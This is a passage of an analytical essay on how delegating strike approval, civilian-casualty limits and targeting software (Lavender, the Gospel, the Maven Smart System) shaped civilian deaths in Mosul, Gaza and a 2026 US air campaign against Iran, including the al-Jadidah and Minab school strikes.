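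Many civilians died in both campaigns, and critics partly blame the new approval rules. This is plausible because a mid-ranking officer may have a narrower view and less time than a four-star general. But it is hard to test because the fighting, the terrain and the amount of civilian harm considered acceptable were changing too.

### From Tampa to Iraq

Until early 2016, nearly every American strike on the Islamic State that might endanger civilians needed formal approval from the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM). By April, the task force running the campaign could approve many of these strikes itself. *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that this authority went to the task force's commander or his deputy. Military Times reported that lower-ranking officers could sometimes decide as well. Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's spokesman, said the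 level of approval depended on "how many civilians we believe are potentially at risk". Strikes that posed the greatest risk to civilians might still be referred to CENTCOM.

Warren said that headquarters had been delegating gradually for about six months, one type of target at a time. Once the staff had seen enough requests to hit oil trucks, for example, they might stop asking to see each request. This seems a sensible way to delegate as long as new requests resemble earlier ones, because headquarters gives up the decisions it understands best.

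The change was meant to speed up approval, because a militant leader driving along an open road may be exposed only briefly, and the opportunity could pass while officers in Tampa considered the request. Warren said that the change would mean faster strikes and not more civilian casualties, and a Pentagon spokesman said that the standards for protecting civilians had not changed. But total civilian deaths could still rise even if every strike met those standards, because faster approval lets aircraft hit targets that would otherwise have escaped, and more strikes at the same risk per strike mean more deaths.

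Official figures were little help in checking this. At the time, the Defense Department acknowledged killing at least 26 civilians in almost two years of bombing that used more than 40,000 bombs. Outside experts told Military Times that the real number of civilian deaths was probably far higher.

### Strikes called from the front

Iraqi forces began to retake Mosul in October 2016, supported by coalition aircraft and by coalition advisers on the ground. Requests for air support normally went to a strike cell, a control centre where an officer called the target engagement authority approves or refuses each strike. DoD Inspector General (2021) describes this officer as central to preventing civilian casualties. The officer must confirm the target's identity and must refuse a strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain.

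In December 2016 a coalition directive let advisers with Iraqi brigades call in strikes without going through a strike cell. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign, later spoke of "minor adjustments" to the written rules of engagement and said their content was classified. The Los Angeles Times reported in March 2017 that Human Rights Watch was worried about the advisers' new power. Its Washington director, Sarah Margon, said the change could explain rising civilian casualties because there were now "less U.S. eyes on the target".

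When the newspaper visited the Baghdad strike cell, Brigadier General Rick Uribe, who approved strikes in many parts of Iraq but not in Mosul, said that a strike could begin if either a coalition official in the field saw the target directly or the cell confirmed it with at least two kinds of intelligence from different sources. The staff scanned the area for civilians, and Iraqi officials had to agree to the strike. The joint terminal attack controller could still call it off at the last moment, for instance if a stranger walked into view. Uribe showed a video from west Mosul in which a militant dragged a small child along. The coalition and the Iraqis had considered a strike but decided against it because of the child.

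An adviser at the front may know the street better than an officer in a distant control centre, and may also have a drone feed. But bypassing the cell gives fewer people a chance to notice the child.

According to *What the Battle for Mosul Teaches the Force*, a US Army review by the Mosul Study Group, the coalition's planned strikes took as long as six to eight weeks to process and approve. The front moved much faster than that, so dynamic targeting became the norm. Vetting, in which intelligence agencies check the quality of the evidence about a target, nominally takes ten days per target, according to the DoD Inspector General. Dynamic targets can therefore skip vetting, though not validation.

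### One bomb in al-Jadidah

On 17 March 2017, an American bomb hit a house in the al-Jadidah district of west Mosul, and more than a hundred civilians died. Isler, a US Air Force brigadier general who investigated the strike for the coalition, gives the official account in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017).

Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service, which led the advance, attacked at about 7 a.m. Its observers saw two Islamic State snipers firing from the second storey of the house and asked for a strike. Iraqi battalion and brigade commanders approved the request. An Iraqi air controller prepared it with coalition advisers and sent it to the coalition's strike cell in Erbil, northern Iraq.

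Staff there looked at intelligence on enemy activity around the house, past reports of where civilians lived, and the positions of friendly troops. The target engagement authority identified the snipers, found that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and chose a GBU-38, a 500-pound-class guided bomb. A delayed fuse was supposed to confine the blast to the second floor. The bomb hit at 8.24, less than an hour and a half after the sighting. It was the sixth of 81 weapon engagements in support of the Iraqi troops that day.

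Engineers later calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the building. But it set off explosives that the Islamic State had stored at the back of the second floor, and the house collapsed. Those explosives had at least four times the bomb's explosive weight. The collapse killed both snipers and 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors. Four more civilians died next door. Witnesses and the press reported another 36 people who may have been inside, but Isler found too little evidence to establish what had happened to them.

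The target engagement authority did not know about the civilians or the explosives. Iraqi soldiers had held the same line for three days and could see the house, but neither they nor the coalition's surveillance aircraft had detected the families entering. Fighters had also knocked holes through the walls between buildings so they could move people and equipment without being seen from outside.

Isler concludes that the approving officer "could not have predicted" that civilians were there. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the officer did not know. Coalition surveillance had shown fighters forcing families out of their homes in the district, and the summary does not explain where the coalition thought those families had gone. Many had accepted a neighbour's invitation to shelter in his house. Uribe's other video, also from west Mosul and less than a month old when he showed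 it, showed militants herding civilians into a building. So the coalition knew that an ordinary-looking house in that part of the city might be full of people, even if it had no sign that this one was.

### Did the new rules matter in al-Jadidah?

Townsend said in March, well before Isler reported, that the rule changes played no part in the al-Jadidah strike. Isler's account supports him on the December directive, because the request went through the Erbil strike cell and so the advisers did not use their new power to bypass it.

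The earlier delegation of approval authority from Tampa probably made little difference either. Under the old rule, the head of CENTCOM had to approve a strike if it might put civilians at risk, and nobody in Erbil thought this one would. If the request had gone to Tampa anyway, the general would presumably have seen the same pictures of an apparently empty house. The delay might have saved the families by accident, if the snipers had moved on or the Iraqis had dealt with them another way. It might also have led to the deaths of Iraqi soldiers.

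The Al-Jadidah strike shows a weakness in any rule that ties the approver's rank to the number of civilians at risk. The rule depends on an estimate, which in this case was too low by more than a hundred. The strike would have needed a very senior officer's approval if anyone had known who was inside, but it looked like a routine request to kill two snipers.

But a single strike that went through a strike cell is not evidence about the strikes that did not, and Margon could still be right about those. A test would compare civilian deaths per strike before and after the directive in similar streets. East Mosul offers a possible comparison, because Iraqi forces were fighting there both before and after the change, from November until 24 January. West Mosul does not, because the assault there began after the change, on 19 February 2017, and conditions were different. The Mosul Study Group describes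 densely populated districts where the Islamic State used residents as shields and buildings obstructed the view of surveillance aircraft. The bombing had also intensified, with coalition aircraft releasing more than 7,000 weapons in January and February, the most in any two months since the campaign began.

The comparison would also need a reliable count of the dead. By March 2017 the coalition had acknowledged 220 civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria since 2014, while Airwars, a monitoring group in London, estimated 2,700 deaths. The DoD Inspector General later found that CENTCOM's forces followed their procedures for approving strikes, but that their records of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions. Margon's explanation is plausible, and so is the simpler one that the coalition was dropping more bombs, and in more crowded areas.

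### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, the Israeli military delegated approval and greatly increased the supply of targets. Much of what is publicly known about the targeting software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli publication, and its sister outlet Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) described the Gospel, which marks buildings that the military believes militants use. *‘Lavender’* (2024) described a program that marks people. The first investigation relies on seven anonymous current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and the second on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war.

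According to these officers, Lavender looks for people who resemble known militants. The military gave it data about members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they had in common. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. It lists being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often changing address among the characteristics that could make someone a suspect. One of +972 Magazine's sources pointed out that people in Gaza change phones all the time during a war. The same is surely true of addresses when most of the population has had to flee, so both signs would become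 less informative during the war, when the military relied on them most.

Somebody had to choose the score above which a person became a target, and the officers said that this cut-off changed. On days with too few targets, according to a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. Under broader definitions of a Hamas operative, it also picked out police officers and civil defence workers. A member of the team that trained Lavender said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which would have led the program to treat some civilian patterns of communication as signs of a militant.

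Choosing the cut-off therefore amounted to target approval for thousands of people at once. The magazine does not identify who chose it.

Other programs located the people on the list. One, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked them and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". He later considered this a serious decision. It was an informal choice, like the filtering of intelligence in a headquarters, and it exposed about 1,200 households to attack.

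### What the officers checked

Before the war, officers who wanted to kill a militant at home had to gather evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, and find out where the person lived and when they were home. This was practical for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October, the Israeli military made every member of the wing a potential target, whatever their rank, and intelligence staff could not investigate tens of thousands of people this way.

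According to +972 Magazine's sources, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that the program had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the program had marked someone.

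For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check was that the target was a man, since the military wings have no women in their ranks. An officer could confirm this by listening to a recording of the person's voice. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still depended on a separate examination of the expected harm to civilians.

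Checking the target's sex could not catch the most common mistake B. described, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, because another man using the phone would pass. The check also would not protect a civilian who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or a police officer whose communications looked like a militant's.

The 10 per cent error rate came from a random sample of several hundred, which is large enough to measure a rate to within a few percentage points. But the result applies only to the cut-off and the definition of "Hamas operative" in use when the staff took the sample. If officers later lowered the cut-off, they would have added people who looked less like known militants, and the error rate among those people was probably higher. The share of the 37,000 who were innocent could therefore well have been larger than a tenth.

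Some of the sources defended the arrangement. One said that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant, so the military had to accept the program's errors. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious because grief and anger can also distort target selection. But it supports using the program to check human decisions, and the officers describe using it mostly in place of their own judgement.

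### The Israeli military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a response to The Guardian, which had published the Lavender story alongside +972 Magazine. The IDF said that it uses no artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military value. The IDF denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

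Part of the IDF's denial is compatible with what the officers said, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did under pressure. But the two sides contradict each other on whether a program that predicts who is a militant exists.

The officers' account of the scoring tool has some support. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that detected "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and chose a threshold, and stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the military had such a tool before the war, but it is not evidence about the 20-second checks.

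The military has been more open about the Gospel. It has credited the system with helping to identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the tools have done more for speed than for accuracy. It also cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

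### How many civilian deaths an officer could accept

There is better evidence for the change in who could approve a strike. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that the Israeli military had loosened its rules of engagement immediately after the 7 October attack. Its main finding, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), was that mid-ranking officers could now order strikes on a wide range of military targets with up to 20 civilians at risk. The Jerusalem Post adds that officers of this rank had never had such freedom before. The new order allowed them to attack militants at home among their families.

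Country News reports that the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to choose or check targets. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed, but said its forces had followed the law.

The figure of 20 matches what +972 Magazine's sources had said eight months earlier. One put the limit for a junior militant at 20 civilians and another at 15. They said the military had previously allowed no civilian deaths in attacks on junior militants. It sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in attacks on battalion and brigade commanders. One source said it authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

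The United States set far lower limits on civilian deaths in its campaign against the Islamic State. The magazine quotes General Peter Gersten, that campaign's deputy commander for operations and intelligence, on the "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths the military would accept for a given target. This value was typically zero for a low-level commander. Gersten needed special permission from the head of CENTCOM for a strike that might kill 15 civilians.

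| Campaign | Civilians at risk | Who could approve |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, until early 2016 | Nearly any risk | Head of CENTCOM |
| Islamic State, from 2016 | Depended on the level of delegation | Task-force commander or deputy, sometimes lower ranks; CENTCOM for some of the most dangerous strikes |
| Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 | Mid-ranking officers |
| Gaza, some senior Hamas commanders | More than 100 | The military command, in at least one case |

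A limit on expected civilian deaths can be the point at which an officer has to ask a superior, who may refuse, or it can be a standing permission for any strike below it. Warren described the first arrangement. +972 Magazine's sources described the second, with the limit applying to all suspected junior militants and nobody weighing the value of killing a particular one against the harm to those around him. The IDF insists that it assesses each strike individually. If so, 20 was only the upper limit of what a mid-ranking officer could approve, and many strikes below it should have failed the assessment. The most useful evidence on this point would be the number of officers who refused such strikes, but neither the IDF's response nor the officers' accounts give a figure.

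As in Mosul, the limit depended on an accurate estimate of who was inside. +972 Magazine's sources disagree about how accurate the estimates were. In the November investigation, one said that the military knew exactly how many civilians an attack on each home would harm. B. said that in the first week officers didn't really count people, because they couldn't tell who was at home. According to Nukta, the New York Times found that the military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the military uses in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

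An officer with a limit of 20 who underestimated the deaths from a strike could follow the rules and still kill many more people than they allowed. The New York Times used data from Airwars to show the effect of the new policy. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count does not show which of those strikes officers expected to kill that many.

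### Separating the approver, the limit and the supply

Suppose a hypothetical headquarters has 100 valid targets, half of them alone and half at home with ten civilians each, and that its estimates are perfect. With a limit of zero civilian deaths per strike, it strikes 50 targets and kills no civilians. If it raises the limit to 20, it strikes all 100 and kills 500 civilians. If it keeps the limit at zero but uses software to find ten times as many targets, in the same proportions, it strikes 500 and still kills no civilians. If it both raises the limit and uses the software, it strikes 1,000 targets and kills 5,000 civilians.

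The example leaves out the approver's rank because anyone who applies the limit gets the same result. Rank matters if a senior officer would refuse strikes that a junior one would allow, or if there are too few senior officers to approve all the strikes. The example also leaves out errors, which killed people in both campaigns. More targets lead to more errors, even with a limit of zero.

In Gaza, B. said, the limit for junior militants fell after the first week from 15 civilians to five. It then became "really difficult for us to attack", he said, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. The limit later rose again. The war, the city and probably the officers were much the same before and after the first change, so the lower limit probably stopped the strikes. This is one officer's recollection of a short period, but it isolates the effect of a single rule better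 than anything else in the accounts of either campaign.

Targeting software probably increased the number of strikes, though it is hard to tell by how much. Israeli forces had hit more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, according to OPB, and a few officers investigating each militant by hand could hardly have kept up. C., another of +972 Magazine's sources, said that because "the targets never end", officers moved straight on to the next one if an attack fell through.

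The timing raises doubts about how much Lavender contributed to the early killing. Its lists received general approval only about two weeks into the war. One source, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said that the tracking lists did not include everyone Lavender had marked until after Israeli brigades entered Gaza, some weeks into the war. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior militants came before the military relied fully on Lavender.

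The military had also widened the range of targets it would attack. By its own count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were "power targets", a category that +972 Magazine's sources said included high-rise blocks and public buildings. The Gospel may have helped to find some of these, but the decision to attack this category of buildings did not come from a program that scores people. The November investigation lists the wider range of targets and the looser limits on civilian deaths alongside the software.

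Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that whether using a system is permissible usually depends more on the context and limits of its use than on the system itself. Lavender fits that argument because, according to the officers, the military had already used it as an auxiliary tool, then changed how much checking it required and how many civilians it would accept killing beside each target.

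The evidence that the approver's rank by itself made a difference is the weakest of the three. In al-Jadidah, a higher approver would probably have had the same mistaken picture. In Gaza, more senior officers approved the most lethal strikes. According to the November investigation, the military command knowingly approved killing hundreds of civilians to reach one Hamas commander. Requiring higher approval for such strikes protects civilians only if senior commanders are less willing to accept civilian deaths.

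Delegation probably mattered because it allowed the other two changes to operate on a large scale. A handful of generals could not have considered thousands of strikes individually. They would have had to refuse or delay most of them, or approve them without review. The Israeli military removed that bottleneck by letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes within a limit of 20 civilian deaths, which also permitted more deaths per strike. The coalition in Iraq removed a similar bottleneck when it delegated approval from Tampa, and it said that its standards had stayed the same. The later changes to its rules were classified, so outsiders can't tell whether its limits on civilian deaths also changed.

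## The Maven Smart System and the 2026 air campaign against Iran

Before a commander can approve a target, a staff has to find, check and rank it and match it to a weapon. The US military now does much of this work in a program called the Maven Smart System. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the software to help them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a primary school.

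American commanders insist that people make every decision to strike, and no evidence has emerged that software ordered an attack. But whoever approves a target relies on others' earlier work. In this campaign, software cut that work from hours to minutes, and some of the staff wrongly believed that the software was checking certain things.

### From sensor data to a fire order

In 2017, American intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, as Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls in his testimony to Congress, *Written Statement for the Record*. The Pentagon founded Project Maven that year to automate this work. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that grew out of the project. Its main contractor is Palantir, a data-integration company that joined after Google withdrew in 2018 over employee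 protests.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes the platform from public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. In a headquarters the work runs roughly like this:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing data | Puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Connect the sources |
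| Detecting objects | Draws a box around anything it classifies as, say, a vehicle | Confirm or reject the label |
| Nominating targets | Collects candidates in a shared workflow | Validate each target and set its priority |
| Pairing with a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel | Choose one |
| Approval and orders | Carries the request to the chain of command, then sends the order to the firing unit | Approve or refuse |
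| Assessment | Displays and stores images of the damage | Analyse the damage |

In American practice, people must perform three of these steps: analysts confirm the labels, the staff validates the target, and someone with engagement authority approves the strike. Maven transmits the target's details and the fire order to an artillery unit only "upon human approval," according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

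In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested an early, simple version of the sequence from a command post in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite pictures for targets, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. They did, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

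The system has since grown. By 2024, CENTCOM, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to its version. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that staffs used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour and that its AI Asset Tasking Recommender suggests a weapon for each.

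Planners can also add sites that an intelligence database already lists as military. For those sites, accurate targeting depends on whether the database entry is still correct, not on how well Maven recognises a tank in a photograph.

Maven also includes large language models, which analysts can use to ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An unnamed official cited by CSIS said the models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The first such model was Anthropic's Claude. During a contract renegotiation, Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work,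 and Anthropic challenged the label in court. A supplier can evidently limit what a force delegates to its software, but only while the force accepts those limits or cannot find another supplier.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps developed much of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

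This is a remarkable gain in output, though the corps was firing at practice targets and the 2003 cell was working in a war. The general who championed the project judged it by the efficiency of targeting, which does not show whether the corps made more or fewer mistakes than the 2003 cell.

Army leaders want to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, where choosing or dismissing a target counts as one decision. If a cell of 20 people made all of them, with one person deciding on each target, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if every target needed a second person's opinion.

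At the operational level, planning air strikes is the slow part, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, also writing for CSET, examine how software might speed it up. The joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day's missions, takes 72 hours, about 24 of which are spent choosing and ranking targets. The cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets, and for each one planners must arrange a weapon, an aircraft, a crew, radio frequencies and often a tanker. Staffs have done most of this planning in spreadsheets and slides, which different commands struggle to keep consistent.

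One of the two authors watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, grow frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. Dynamic targeting could not handle them because only a few aircraft are on call for it. Software that kept one current list and rescheduled aircraft around it would give a commander more control over the campaign. It might also save lives, since a staff working from an outdated list can bomb the wrong place or its own side.

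This remains a proposal, because nobody has built such a system for the whole air tasking cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the main obstacle is access to data, not the software. Individual units keep much of the necessary information in their own file formats, which no central system can read. They were writing about aircraft and ammunition, but the same problem affects what a headquarters knows about its targets.

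The Pentagon has decided to rely on Maven for the long term. On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg announced in a memo that it would become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition program with its own budget line. He gave the Chief Digital and AI Office, which Stanley heads, 30 days to take over responsibility for overseeing it. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system. According to Stanley, more than 50,000 people were using the platform by May, from deployed units to the President. Stanley told Congress that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million.

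### Fordow: a strike settled before take-off

On 21 June 2025, eight months before the war, seven American B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to attack Iran's nuclear sites while a second group flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. In about 25 minutes the bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary by Burak Oktenli, points out that the lead pilot over Fordow had little left to decide, because others had chosen the site, the type of bomb and the number to drop. The choice of bomb went back years, to test drops of a weapon designed for deeply buried targets.

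The commentary calls this authority "built in advance", and distinguishes it from pre-delegation, in which a commander on the spot receives discretion to act within set rules. The B-2 crews had a script and very little discretion, like the F-16 pilot with coordinates on a cloudy night. The commentary's argument depends on when people exercised their judgement. At Fordow they did so before the attack, with time to check their information, and nobody had to improvise during it.

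It presents the 2026 campaign as the opposite case, in which the pace of operations displaced deliberation. For NATO this would be an institutional problem as well as a moral one, because a national representative needs time to review the target, the intelligence and the legal basis before using a member's veto. If software cuts that time to seconds, representatives would still formally hold the veto but be unable to use it.

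### More than 13,000 targets

CENTCOM published running totals for the 2026 campaign, Operation Epic Fury, in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Together with its commander's figure for the first day, they give this picture:

| Period ending | Total targets struck | Rough daily average since the previous total |
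|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | |
| 12 March | About 6,000 | 420 |
| 28 March | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| 6 April | More than 13,000 | 220 |

The pace of the campaign was highest on the first day and then fell. Planners may have started with a long prepared list of targets and then had to find new ones. Ekelhof warned in 2018 that NATO might face this problem. The drop could also reflect fewer sorties or a deliberate choice to slow down.

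These totals cover the whole campaign and don't separate the targets that Maven detected from those it only ranked, paired with a weapon, or carried through an approval process that people would have completed anyway. CSIS describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Even if that is right, striking 1,000 targets in a day also requires enough aircraft and missiles nearby.

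Officials also describe the time saved in different ways. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that processes that had taken hours or days now took seconds. Stanley said in a single testimony that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region "from weeks to hours". These claims presumably refer to different tasks. None of them measures how long a commander spent on a decision.

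In a sworn declaration, the same official credits AI with helping to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the document is authentic, and Common Dreams reported that the passage concerned a version of Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's xAI, running inside Maven. The official writes that the model "enabled" the strikes. That word could describe a model that summarises documents for a busy analyst or one that chooses which targets the analyst will look at, though the second has far more influence over who dies.

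The President ordered the campaign and CENTCOM ran it. Under American doctrine, each target goes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, weapons planners, lawyers and operational commanders before it reaches a launch crew. Maven was used between the first intelligence and the later reviews. CENTCOM gave totals without saying how many officers could approve a target, what rank they held or how many targets they turned down.

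### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawks hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the investigation, based on officials who took part and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Many other outlets have repeated these officials' claims, but the claims still come from one set of sources describing an unpublished report.

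The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still classified it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated the school from the base. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but the entry did not change.

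In late February 2026 CENTCOM sought strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. The Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staffs had taken hours to prepare such target lists, including assessing how each target served the operation's objectives, but much of that work now took several minutes.

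Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence and relied on it to do so, but the software did not perform this check. It is not clear why they expected it to. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data", and people who know its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

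This was an unusual form of automation bias, because people seem to have treated the absence of a warning on the screen as a sign that somebody or something had verified the site. It is much harder for an officer to notice a missing warning than to question a recommendation that looks odd.

Specialists in reducing civilian harm might have noticed the school at the Minab site. The Pentagon had built up units for this work after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one. No one from the team reviewed the site, partly because it was so small and partly because of a decision to keep it out of planning. The team's reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, so CENTCOM could skip them without breaking a rule. The officials were unsure whether a review would have saved the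 school.

The accounts disagree about the images the planners used. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that the targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But imagery that old would date from around 2019, and commercial images already showed the walls and the playground by then. Either the planners' images were older than reported, or someone failed to recognise the school in them. A rule against using old imagery would have prevented the first mistake, but preventing the second would require examining the images more carefully.

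United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to regard the Minab school strike as a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the investigators classed the strike as indiscriminate and that the White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, saying it had accomplished nothing.

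After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some anomalies. The check that the staff had imagined was therefore possible to build, but apparently nobody had required it.

### Was speed the cause?

The RUSI commentary argues that the compressed cycle was at fault because it removed the time in which somebody would have checked the data. It also responds to the objections that Fordow was an easier problem and that no military can script every operation. According to the commentary, both are partly right, but the Minab site was not hard to find either, and the problem was that no step required anyone to ask whether old data was still accurate.

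That diagnosis of the missing step is persuasive. The contrast with Fordow is less so, because the attack on the school was also, in important respects, settled in advance. The school was a fixed building that had been in American files for years. Planners had put it on a list of targets for the first day and matched it to a Tomahawk, a missile that needs a mission plan before launch. Under NATO doctrine, this looks like deliberate targeting, which is supposed to leave time for checks.

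There was also no rush in 2019, or at the later reviews that left the database unchanged. The peacetime process had several years to correct the entry and did not. The officials say that speed made the staff hurry, and it probably removed the last chance to notice the error, but the error came from two databases that did not share information. An extra week would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent photograph or search the other system. This supports the commentary's practical recommendation that someone should have to confirm the data at a point that others can inspect. It gives much less support to the idea that early choices are safer than late ones, because early choices can become outdated, and the Minab classification was the oldest choice in the chain.

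### Influence without authority

Cooper wrote during the war that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". There are serious reasons to find that reassuring. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unexamined because it had too few analysts. Software that works through the backlog may find signs of civilians as well as the enemy. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, accepts AI that supports the process of finding and striking a target, but not AI that controls that process. By that standard, Maven is acceptable as long as people validate the target, lawyers review it and an officer approves it.

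People have also made serious targeting errors without Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. A fair comparison would set Maven against the overworked, fallible staffs it replaced.

The objection to relying on human approval is that it comes last, after earlier choices have determined what officers can approve. If the detector misses an object, no officer considers it. People review the highest-ranked candidates first, when they are least tired. The first weapon the recommender lists may become the default, which also determines the size of the explosion. Lavender's scores influenced decisions in Gaza in this way, though no officer gave Lavender the power to approve strikes.

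The people who configure the software also influence decisions. Probasco notes that Maven can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role and clearance, which is necessary for protecting secrets and working with allies. Whoever sets those permissions therefore determines what a lawyer or an allied officer can see. Decision support systems of this kind also let users redesign the workflow, for example so that several steps happen at once. If a lawyer reviews a target while an analyst is still confirming what it is, the lawyer may approve an attack on a target that turns out to be misidentified. An officer who rearranged those steps by written order would know that this was a command decision, but someone who does it on a screen may see it as a matter of convenience.

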